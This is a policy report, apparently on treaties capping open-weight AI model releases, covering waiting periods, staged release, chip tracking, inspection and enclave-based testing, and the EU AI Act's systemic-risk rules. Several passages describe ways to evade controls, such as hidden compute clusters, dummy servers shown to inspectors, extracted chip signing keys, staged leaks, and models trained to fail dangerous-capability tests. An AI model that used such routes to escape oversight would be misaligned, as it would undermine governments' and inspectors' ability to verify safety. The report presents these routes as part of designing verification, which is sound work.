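|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.02 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 5 | 10 | Wait |
| Large benefits from early release | 0.02 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 15 | 10 | Publish now |
| Delay reveals little | 0.02 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 5 | 2 | Publish now |
| Delay reveals little, but the harm is far worse | 0.02 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 5 | 20 | Wait |

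With the starting values, the expected loss is 20 from publishing now and 5 + 10 = 15 from waiting. If p, H and D stay the same, waiting is worse than publishing now when q is below 0.25.

"Publish now" in the table means only that publishing now is better than publishing later. Not publishing at all may be better still. Suppose a release would bring total benefits of 18. The expected harm is initially 20, so the developer shouldn't publish yet. If it waits and no danger appears, the chance of a hidden danger falls from 2% to about 1%, and the expected harm falls to about 10. Waiting also reduces the benefit by 5, to 13, but this is more than the expected harm, so the developer can then publish. When q is 0.1, waiting without finding a danger lowers the expected harm only to about 18, so the developer should keep the weights private.

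So a lot depends on q, and hosted use alone probably doesn't make it very high. Millions of customers will find abilities that a test team missed, but they use the model behind filters and under monitoring, and a competent attacker who expects the weights in two months has good reason to stay quiet until then. Waiting reveals more if independent testers use the time to retrain the model and search for dangerous abilities.

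Longer waits also bring diminishing returns. Suppose each month of delay subtracts 2.5 from the net gain, and the chance of revealing the danger is 30% after one month, 50% after two, 60% after three and 65% after four. With p and H as before, the net gain from waiting is 3.5 for one month, 5 for two, 4.5 for three and 3 for four. Two months is best, and a treaty that required a year's wait would do worse than one that required no wait.

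The formula leaves out the preparation defenders can do during a delay even if nobody discovers anything new. If they use the two months to reduce the harm from an undiscovered danger by a fifth, the gain from waiting rises from 10 to 12, before subtracting the losses from delay. The formula also leaves out competition. If a firm outside the treaty publishes an equally capable model halfway through the wait, most of the harm will happen anyway and waiting longer will achieve little. The treaty body should be able to end the wait early in that case.

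### Margins, waiting periods and stages

A capability cap already needs a safety margin for abilities that testers fail to draw out. Since copies last, it needs a further allowance for what people will later learn to do with the same weights. If M is the measured score, L the limit, m the margin for testing errors and u the allowance for later improvement, a developer may

publish only if M < L − m − u

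Suppose a treaty sets a limit of 20 steps on AISI's simulated corporate network. If testers may have missed three steps, and better tools might add four while the model still matters, a model must score below 13 to be released. GLM-5.2, which stalled after step 11, would pass. A compute cap can allow for later improvements by using a lower threshold. If those improvements are worth as much as doubling a published model's training compute, a cap meant to keep models below the equivalent of 10^25 FLOP has to be set at 5 × 10^24.

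The simplest rule is a minimum period of hosted use before a model's weights are published. Moonshot waited twelve days with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A 90-day minimum would have added 78 days, leaving the model 142 days behind the closed frontier on publication instead of 64. Such a delay would be a real disadvantage for people who need open models, and it would apply to every release, safe or not. A treaty could limit the wait to models near the cap.

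A waiting period makes little sense under a pure compute cap, because a model's training compute does not change during the wait. The treaty has to state which findings during the wait would block release, and in practice these would be findings of some dangerous capability. Any compute cap with a waiting period therefore also needs part of a capability cap.

The developer should also have to get approval again at the end of the wait. DeepSeek's December policy, which is no longer on its website, has a similar rule. ChinaTechNews reports that the policy requires one approval to host a model and another to publish it.

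**Staged release.** *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues for release in tiers instead of a choice between open and closed. A developer might first offer a hosted service to selected customers, then to everyone, and then let customers retrain the model without receiving its weights. This last stage would show the developer some of what people will do with an open version.

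Giving the weights to a trusted group first can carry a high risk of a leak. If a hundred laboratories receive them and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The early stages should therefore avoid giving out complete weights. Casper and colleagues discuss technical ways to do this, but none is ready for large models. A developer can keep part of the model on its own servers, but this makes the model slow to run, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Methods for running a model in encrypted form can handle only tens of millions of weights.

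No developer described a staged release in the reports that Casper and colleagues examined. Z.AI has since staged the release of GLM-5.3, so at least one leading open developer finds the idea workable.

Someone will eventually find that a published model can do something the cap was meant to prevent, and the parties need to agree in advance on a rule for this. At a minimum, the developer should tell the treaty body quickly and hold back new versions and related models until testers have examined them. 程 reports that DeepSeek plans to follow public reports and research on its released models and take complaints from users, which is a start.

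The treaty body should then find out why the cap didn't prevent the model's release. Under a capability cap, it can add the missing test or widen the margin. Under a compute cap, it can only lower the limit, which also blocks harmless models of the same size. It also shouldn't let developers release other models on the grounds that they only match this one.

Penalties are harder to design, because developers who face punishment for a danger that the official tests missed will avoid looking for such dangers after release. It seems better to protect developers that followed the procedure and report dangers promptly, and to punish those that hid what they knew.

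### What can still be done after publication

Khawam argues that export controls can still work once weights are public, "but only at the right chokepoints". For a treaty, the most obvious chokepoints are the websites that distribute weights and the large computing services that run them.

Members could require sites such as Hugging Face to remove a listed model. Removal would make the model much harder for casual users to find, but people could download many copies first. gpt-oss-120b was downloaded about 3 million times a month, or 100,000 times a day, so an order that took a week would have come after some 700,000 downloads, many of them presumably repeats. People would also upload altered copies under other names. Casper and colleagues report that common modifications can make existing hidden markers undetectable, and that tracing which models descend from which across Hugging Face would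 take millions of comparisons.

Computing services may be the better target for the largest models. Most people would have to rent the hardware to run a model as big as Kimi K3, and providers could refuse to offer a listed model or check the identity of customers who want it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) calls for governments to abandon ineffective export controls, but it also argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse.

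This measure does not affect models that can run on a laptop or attackers who have a private cluster. A provider that rents out bare machines may not know what its customers run on them, and catching violations depends on inspection. The measure also becomes weaker as hardware gets cheaper. It would be most effective in the first year or two after a release, when the model is most likely to be ahead of defences.

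Broad controls on open models face stronger opposition, and the arguments for them are weaker. An article in Just Security argues that export controls would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about domestic misuse. The second objection is weaker against a treaty, because all members would apply the rule domestically.

The first is already disputed in the United States. In September 2026 Lawfare described a push to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. A treaty could require much less of these firms: to stop serving a short list of named models that had crossed a red line, whichever country the developer came from.

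## What inspectors can verify under each cap

A release cap is easier to check than a training cap, partly because it forbids something public. People can break a training cap in secret, so enforcing one means keeping track of most of the world's AI chips. Under a release cap, inspectors can also require a developer to show that its model is within the limit before it gets permission to publish. The evidence needed depends on whether the cap limits compute or capability.

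*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking of compute into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a country's declared computing matches its government's description, and that the country has no large-scale undeclared computing. A compute-based release cap mainly requires the first check, while the training caps in the published treaty drafts require both.

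### Following the chips

The evidence is strongest for the first stage, chip production. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that inspectors could already record each new AI chip at the factory and follow it to a monitored data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a few plants.

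Chips that firms have already sold are harder to follow. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the company that owns them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these with more work, but that about a million chips would still be unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of individual sites covers 15% of the chips, though Epoch AI only looked for large sites.

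Inspectors can already visit a declared site and check serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate such visits as highly effective but costly. They also describe how people can fool an inspector. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly replaced the missing servers with dummies carrying manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors should therefore read the labels and also check that the machines work.

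Inspectors could also use reply times to check a chip's location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies the chip's secret signing key as the main weakness. Someone who extracts the key can answer from another machine closer to the server.

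*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges this method the most robust and feasible one if physical inspections back it up, but warns of significant shortcomings. The American chip industry association called the idea "potentially infeasible" in March. Nvidia, a member of the association, apparently disagrees in private. Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored a bill requiring location checks, says Nvidia's representatives told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Congress was still considering the bill in mid-November.

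### What a hidden site could train

Koopmanschap and Barten find that as the compute threshold falls, detecting hidden facilities is the first part of enforcement to fail. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, which is roughly 10,000 H100-class chips. A site that size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled equipment, which look odd on a small building. A 1,000-chip site can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

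Electricity records have a similar limit. A site with 100 chips draws about 0.1 MW, no more than millions of ordinary businesses.

To see what a hidden site could do, assume that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, about 40% of an H100's top speed. The time needed to reach a cap is

time = cap / (number of chips × 4 × 10^14)

A site with 10,000 chips, about the smallest that satellites reliably find, could break a cap of 10^25 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

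| Chips at the site | How visible it is | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Practically invisible | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 100 | Fits in a container | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | Cooled like a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | Usually visible to satellites | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
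| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

A cap of 10^27 FLOP is fairly easy to police, because a violator would have to hide about 100,000 chips for most of a year. At 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's proposed limit, 1,000 chips in an unremarkable building could break the cap every month. Satellites won't find them, so inspectors would depend almost entirely on chip records, which would have to be nearly complete. If only 0.1% of the world's chips were missing from the records, those roughly 20,000 chips could reach 10^25 FLOP in two weeks.

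MIRI's draft exempts 16-chip clusters from monitoring. Such a cluster would need only 18 days (a week at full speed) to reach the draft's approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP, but about five years to reach its ban threshold of 10^24. The owner could easily cross the approval threshold unnoticed, but couldn't realistically cross the ban threshold alone. Sixty such clusters together could cross the ban threshold in a month, if their owners found a way to train one model over ordinary network connections.

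The 10 MW figure comes from a single study of satellite images, which found every site above that size in its sample and missed four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But the study didn't test deliberately hidden sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

The remaining human sources are whistleblowers and staff interviews. Baker and colleagues consider programmes for both close to ready, since they need no new technology, but are unsure how well they would work against loyal staff. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests rewarding informants as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The Commission gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. The paper also suggests international search warrants, modelled on the short-notice inspections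 that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows at any site in a member country. No member has ever requested such an inspection, which makes it doubtful that governments would use the power against a rival's data centre on thin evidence.

### Checking a declared run

A developer that wants to publish a model under a compute cap has to show how much computation went into it. The most direct way is for inspectors to repeat parts of the training. One version would work like this:

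1. During training, the developer regularly saves the weights and records the code and data it used between one save and the next.
2. It gives inspectors a hash of each save. A hash is a short code that a standard formula computes from a file, and changing any part of the file produces a different code.
3. Inspectors later pick some intervals at random and re-run them on computers that both sides trust.
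4. They check that each re-run arrives at the next save, and that the last save matches the weights the developer wants to publish.

If a tenth of the intervals are false and inspectors re-run 30, the chance that they catch at least one is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. If the run has 1,000 intervals, re-running 30 takes 3% of the original computation. For a 10^25 FLOP run, that would take 1,000 trusted chips about nine days.

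The protocol needs a computing site that the United States and China both trust, and nobody has built one. It also requires access to code and weights, which Scher and Thiergart think governments may come to guard as closely as the location of nuclear weapons. Chips don't always produce exactly the same result when they repeat a computation, so inspectors would have to accept near matches, which leaves some room for cheating.

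Re-running training intervals also misses computation outside the declared run. If a developer used an undeclared larger model to write the training data, every interval would still pass. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) finds it "quite difficult" to tell from a model alone whether it learned from another model, but easier if the auditor also has an earlier version of it. Checkpoints saved during the declared run could provide that earlier version.

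A training cap also requires inspectors to show that a data centre did nothing else with its chips. In "compute accounting", they add up the work they have verified and compare it with what the chips could have done. Over 90 days, 10,000 chips can perform about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The operator has to account for at least 68% of that to rule out a secret 10^25 FLOP run, and 97% to rule out a 10^24 FLOP run.

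The second figure is probably out of reach at present. Scher and Thiergart point out that developers often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a run declared as 10^25 FLOP may actually use 1.5 × 10^25. An inspector who can't tell repeated operations from other work could miss 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than DeepSeek needed for R1.

Inspectors could instead make large runs physically impractical. Training a large model quickly requires thousands of chips to exchange data fast, while answering users' requests requires far fewer. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Inspectors could check the cabling and install cameras without seeing any code, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take less than a year to set up. By the arithmetic above,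 one group would need about six years to reach 10^25 FLOP but only seven and a half months to reach 10^24. Better methods for training over slow connections would weaken the limit further.

Monitoring inside or beside the chips would be more precise but needs development. A sealed device next to each chip could log its work and disable the chip if anyone tampers with it. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that people could probably get around both on-chip and attached devices until research made substantial progress. Measuring electricity use is simpler, but a developer could disguise training by running it perhaps 20% slower. Until better tools exist, the dependable fallback is to switch off any chips inspectors can't check.

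### What testers need under a capability cap

Under a capability cap, inspectors need the finished weights so that they can retrain the model as an attacker would, but they don't need to know where or for how long the developer trained it.

Inspectors must also know that the model they test is the one the developer will publish. This is a problem with hosted models, because developers often change them between outside testing and launch. With open weights, a hash nearly solves it. The inspectors compute the hash of the files they receive, the treaty body publishes it, and on release day anyone can compare it with the hash of the download. A developer that fixed a bug in the meantime would have to submit the new files.

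Test questions have to stay secret, because a developer that sees them could train its model to fail the ones that test for dangerous abilities. Some questions are also hazardous in themselves, so a government with a good test of whether a model can help with biological weapons may not want a rival to read it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) adds that methods for drawing out a model's full ability could help a rival improve its own systems. Governments will therefore be most reluctant to send their best testers as inspectors.

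Secrecy matters most to the developer if the model fails the test, because the weights of a model that passes will soon be public anyway. After a failure, the test site holds a copy of a model that the treaty body has just found too dangerous to publish, and a leak would cause the harm the cap is meant to prevent.

Export law could also hinder inspectors' tests. The American order that led Anthropic to disable Mythos 5 in June applied to every foreign person, which would include a foreign inspector. In October, China proposed restricting exports of AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). A treaty would probably need to exempt official testing from both countries' rules.

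### Who gets to call a model dangerous

Open models bring customers and influence to the country they come from, so a government has reason to want a rival's model judged too dangerous to publish and its own judged safe. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes a similar problem among companies, which have more incentive to steer a test towards their own strengths when more depends on the score.

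A government can favour its own firm without falsifying anything by stopping tests early, since a model looks safer when testers put in less effort. If a rival's team then gets a high score, the government can reply that a high score doesn't necessarily mean danger, as *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes.

Governments already test foreign models. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly examined the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July for a preliminary assessment of its cyber capabilities (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 reached step 17 of the attack on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Nothing suggests that the agencies tested K3 unfairly, but whether it complied with a treaty could depend heavily on the treaty's rule. K3 would pass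 a rule that limited the average to 20 steps, but because it completed the attack at least once, as the headline indicates, it would fail a rule that banned any model that had ever done so. Each government would know before negotiations started which rule suited it.

A treaty could reduce bias by letting either side's testers block a release, but only with a result that a neutral team can reproduce within an agreed budget. A team that says a model completed 25 steps can hand over its logs for another team to repeat the run, but no one can prove that nobody will ever get the model past step 12. Under this rule, a state that wanted to stop a rival's model would have to find a real danger, and going easy on a domestic model would achieve little if the rival tested it harder. The drawback is that testers would have to reveal their method to at least the neutral team.

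### Enclaves and joint test sites

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports a way to test a model while keeping both sides' secrets. The researchers ran Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on confidential questions without giving Google the questions or the testers the weights. The questions included some on weapons and cyberattacks, from a reserve set that no model had processed before.

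The test took place in a secure enclave, where the chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Before sending anything, each side gets a signed hash of the software the enclave is running and checks it against software that side has agreed to trust. Both sides then send their material encrypted. The test runs only after both have approved the code, and it outputs only the agreed results.

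For a proprietary model this is impressive, and the encryption slows computation by less than 5%. The pilot still required a good deal of trust in Google, which employs many of the paper's authors. Outsiders couldn't inspect all of the model's code, and Google's services signed and checked the report on what the enclave was running. The pilot also used a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 would need 35 H100s just to hold its weights.

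A more basic problem between rival states is that an enclave is secure only if the chip's manufacturer doesn't help the other side break into it. The manufacturers in this pilot, Intel and Nvidia, are American, so China's government would have to believe that neither had given the US government a way in. If the chips were Chinese, the US government would need the same assurance about China's. Scher and Thiergart also warn that Nvidia's protection isn't designed to withstand advanced physical attacks, which a state could attempt.

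Enclaves work better for fixed lists of questions than for hostile fine-tuning, where testers use each result to decide what to try next. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes attaching secure devices to the chips. These devices could prove that a test ran on the right model while hiding its contents, but a tester who has to improvise would still need more access.

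Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors test models in a data centre that both sides trust. It could be in a third country, with no outside network connection, guards from both sides, and hardware that each side had been able to take apart. Testers would bring in the weights and questions and take out only the agreed findings. About 1,000 chips would probably be enough for fine-tuning, and the same site could re-run declared training. This arrangement wouldn't be foolproof, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes an assessment that the strictest audits, designed to catch active deception, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

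Still, a joint site looks like the best investment for either kind of release cap. It is far smaller than a worldwide system for monitoring chips, and developers would have a reason to cooperate because they would need its approval to publish.

### After the weights are public

Once someone publishes a model, testers can download it and test it however they like, without the developer's cooperation or an enclave. But if the release broke the cap, they are too late to prevent it. Z.AI published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) completed its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July. Moonshot left a little more time for testing before the weights were due, launching Kimi K3 on 16 July and promising the weights by 27 July. Eleven days is enough for a preliminary test, but probably not for thorough hostile fine-tuning.

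Inspectors will find it much harder to prove from the published file that a model broke a compute cap. The weights show how large the model is and how many weights it uses per token, but not how many tokens the developer trained it on. DeepSeek-V3 would have crossed 10^25 FLOP at 45 trillion training tokens, by the usual formula. DeepSeek reports using a third of that, but inspectors can't confirm the figure from the file alone.

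Researchers can infer some facts about a model's training from its weights. *WARP* (2026) estimates the mixture of subjects in the training data, but its experiments are on BERT and GPT-2, which are tiny by today's standards, and the mixture doesn't show how much data was used. A treaty shouldn't rely on such methods. It could instead make publishing without prior approval a breach, at least for models large enough to plausibly exceed the cap. Inspectors would then only have to check whether a model's hash was on the approved list. Ordinary users also publish altered copies of approved models, which have different hashes, so the treaty would need a separate rule for those.

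When a model is uploaded anonymously, inspectors may not know whom to hold responsible, but they can often identify its origin if it is an altered version of a known model. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared the weights of 176 models from 16 families to determine which came first, and got 95.3% of parent-and-child decisions right. The method still worked after they added noise to the weights or deleted some of them. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) also traces ancestry, using mathematical patterns in the weights.

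These methods need something to compare the upload with. A leaked closed model may have no related public models, so the treaty body would need a confidential record of such patterns from each closed model above the cap. Hashes wouldn't work, since a leaker could alter the hash by changing one weight. An error rate of about one in twenty is also too high to justify sanctions without other evidence, and a state trying to disguise a model would do more than add random noise.

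Inspectors who trace a model to its developer may still not know who published it. An employee may have leaked it, a foreign agency may have stolen it, or the developer may have released it on purpose and called it a theft. If the treaty always punished the developer, firms would guard their weights carefully, but a rival could steal a model and publish it to get its developer punished. If the treaty never punished the developer, any firm could avoid the cap by staging a leak.

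A workable rule might require developers to meet a security standard, keep tamper-proof records of who copied the weights, and report a theft within days. A developer that complied would escape punishment unless inspectors found evidence that it was involved in the theft. The rule would treat a developer that couldn't produce its records as the publisher of the weights.

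## Open-source exemptions and systemic-risk models in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act already sorts AI models by training compute and treats openly published ones differently, so treaty negotiators can see how some of these ideas work in law. It attaches duties to putting a model on the European market but does not cap release, so a developer that fulfils those duties may publish the weights of a model of any size.

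The relevant duties fall on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. DeepSeek used over thirty times that much compute to train V3. The strictest duties apply only to systemic-risk models, a class meant for the most advanced general-purpose models. The guidelines explain how the Commission will apply the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively.

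### What the open-source exemption covers

*Article 53* gives providers four main duties. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give documentation to businesses that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt providers of open-source models from both kinds of documentation and from appointing a representative. These providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because publishing weights reveals little about that data.

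The guidelines give two reasons for the exemptions: open models help research and the economy, and publishing a model already makes it fairly transparent. Neither reason has much to do with how dangerous the model is. Both exemptions end when a model enters the systemic-risk class. This makes sense, because a regulator assessing a dangerous model needs a contact in Europe, as well as test results and training details that aren't in the weights.

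"Open source" in the Act is narrower than open-weight release. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. A research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that requires large companies to get separate permission. Mistral published Large 2 in 2024 under a research licence, and Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request permission. Anyone can download either model, but neither seems to qualify for the exemption.

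The provider can't charge for the model either, though it may sell optional services. Moonshot's paid API should therefore be compatible with the exemption as long as the weights are free. Collecting users' personal data counts as charging unless the provider uses the data solely for security.

Developers can check users' identities and ban dangerous uses in the licence without losing the open-source exemption, if the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate. But such bans are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues point to reports that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence forbade.

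### From 10^25 FLOP to systemic risk

The Act classifies a model as systemic-risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Under *Article 51* in the European Commission's edition of the Act, regulators presume that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A provider can dispute this presumption, and the Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as systemic-risk.

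*Article 52* in the same European Commission edition requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. The Commission may therefore learn about a model months before finished weights are available to test.

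The provider can argue in its notification that the model is an exception. It might submit benchmark scores, or forecast scores if training isn't finished, with details of the model's design and data. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its systemic-risk duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, those duties end, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

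A provider can't avoid the systemic-risk classification by pointing to its model's safeguards, because the guidelines treat safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk rather than as evidence that a model has none. This approach suits open-weight models because users can often remove the safeguards.

The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic-risk model using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. They include the model's size, training data and compute, its benchmark results and autonomy, and how many people use it. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market when at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Registered users are easy to count for a hosted service, but people who download weights often don't register with anyone. A provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after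 six months.

DeepSeek-R1 shows why this second route matters. It rivalled the best closed models but fell below the threshold, so DeepSeek would not have had to notify the Commission. The Commission could consider designating a model like R1, but its power to do so took effect only in August 2025, after R1's release in January. Özcan and colleagues warned that year against a two-tier system in which closed models are rigorously scrutinised and similarly capable open ones are not scrutinised much. Ending the exemptions for systemic-risk models should prevent this above 10^25 FLOP, but below that threshold much depends on how readily the Commission uses the Annex XIII criteria to designate models.

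The definition of high-impact capabilities also changes as the most advanced models improve. The guidelines state that it does not refer to a fixed level, so a model that matches the leaders today may fall outside the definition in two years, even if it can do just as much harm. This works for a law that aims its heaviest duties at a few leading developers, but it would work badly as the limit in a release cap, because any cap set relative to other models tends to loosen.

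The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP, but the Commission can change it through a delegated act, which is secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. It is supposed to do so when needed to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art. That could mean lowering it because algorithms have improved, or raising it because leading developers now use far more compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, what took 10^25 FLOP when the Act entered into force in August 2024 takes about 8 × 10^23 today.

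### What counts towards the total

The guidelines settle several questions about counting that the treaty drafts leave open or answer differently.

| Computation | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including answers the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges or builds on | Yes |
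| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | No |
| Training the larger model used for distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | No |
| Repeating operations to save memory | No |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | No |

Counting discarded answers closes much of the gap in reinforcement learning. The rule on distillation is much more lenient. Suppose a laboratory uses 9 × 10^23 FLOP to train a model on a trillion private tokens written by a larger model. The larger model took 10^26 FLOP to train and uses 200 billion weights per token, so writing the text takes about 2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^12, or 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The EU total leaves out the larger model's training and comes to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eighth of the threshold. Aguirre's rule would include that training, which would bring the total to over 10^26 FLOP.

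Developers can estimate total training compute from chip time or from the model's design, and they count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Their estimate may be off by up to 30%, so a developer that reports 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used almost 1.3 × 10^25. That error is tolerable for a duty to notify, but a treaty that banned release at 10^25 would have to specify whether a developer may release a model when the margin of error spans the threshold. Developers also leave out repeated operations, which makes the total harder to check against chip activity.

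### When a modifier becomes the provider

Anyone can retrain an open model, so the Commission had to decide when someone who does so takes on a provider's duties. It decided that the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is one third of the compute used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other.

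Training gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the limit is about 1.7 × 10^24. Reaching it would cost roughly $2.3 million, assuming H100s run at 40% of their top speed and rent for $2 an hour. People can strip a model's refusals for a tiny fraction of that, so someone who uploads an unguarded copy would normally not become a provider. The Commission calls the limit only indicative, and could presumably make an exception for a cheap change that greatly increased the risk, provided it noticed the copy.

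A modifier who passes the limit on a systemic-risk model takes on the systemic-risk duties too. For a model below that class, a modifier who passes the limit only has to document its own changes and the data it added.

The one-third rule can also let a model exceed 10^25 FLOP without anyone having to notify the Commission. Suppose a developer publishes a model trained with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and another firm adds 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, but the addition is well under a third of the original, so the second firm doesn't become a provider. Further firms could each add more in the same way. The Commission admits that few modifications currently meet its criterion and calls the criterion mainly forward-looking.

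### How the Code of Practice treats open weights

Providers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025, to show that they comply. It has chapters on transparency and copyright, and a safety and security chapter for systemic-risk models. Providers that don't sign must show compliance another way. The Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with the Code's, and warns that they may get more requests for information and access.

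Under the safety chapter, how well safeguards must withstand hostile fine-tuning depends on how the developer releases the model. One of the measures the Code lists is to withhold the weights at first. Özcan and colleagues add that, because developers can hardly monitor open models after release, the Code emphasises pre-release safeguards, clear documentation, and telling downstream users about the risks.

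Signatories also agree to put a model on the market only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. For open weights this resembles a capability cap, since a signatory that found the risks unacceptable would have to keep the weights private. But each company defines its own risk levels and judges whether the risks are acceptable. It must send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model around the time of launch, but doesn't need the office's approval.

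The Code also lets a provider skip independent outside evaluation of a given risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have gone through the Code's full risk process or been on the market before the Code appeared, and the provider must know enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks can exceed the reference model's by no more than a negligible margin, so repeated comparisons leave much less room for the accepted level to rise than a rule allowing 5% more each time. Passing the comparison reduces the testing required but doesn't give permission to publish the model.

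Signatories also don't have to meet the Code's standard for protecting a model's weights from theft if the model is less capable than one that anybody can download. That threshold rises with every stronger open release, as under the withdrawn American export rule.

### Kimi K3 under the Act

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a useful test case because its training compute is uncertain and it was among the strongest open models when it came out in July 2026.

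K3 is clearly a general-purpose model, since it generates text and took far more than 10^23 FLOP to train. Putting its weights in a public repository for download in the EU counts as placing the model on the market, even if the download is free. The provider is Moonshot, not the website that hosts the files. If Moonshot's licence meets the open-source conditions and K3 is not a systemic-risk model, Moonshot needs only a copyright policy and a summary of the content used for training.

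K3 may exceed the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If it is as sparse as DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, training took roughly 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At this sparsity, Moonshot could have stayed under the threshold only by using fewer than about 11 trillion tokens, less than DeepSeek used for V3. Moonshot knows the true figures, and if K3 is above the threshold, it should have notified the Commission before or early in the training run.

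Moonshot could then try to rebut the presumption. In the British and American agencies' tests, K3 got much less far through the simulated network attack than the leading American models, which is a reasonable argument that it did not match the most advanced models in cyberattack. But the Commission would consider all of K3's abilities and how far it exceeded the threshold. The test in the guidelines is also whether a model is "amongst" the most advanced, which suggests a group of leaders. The Commission would probably reject the argument, because K3 is one of the best open models in the world and is at nearly three times the threshold.

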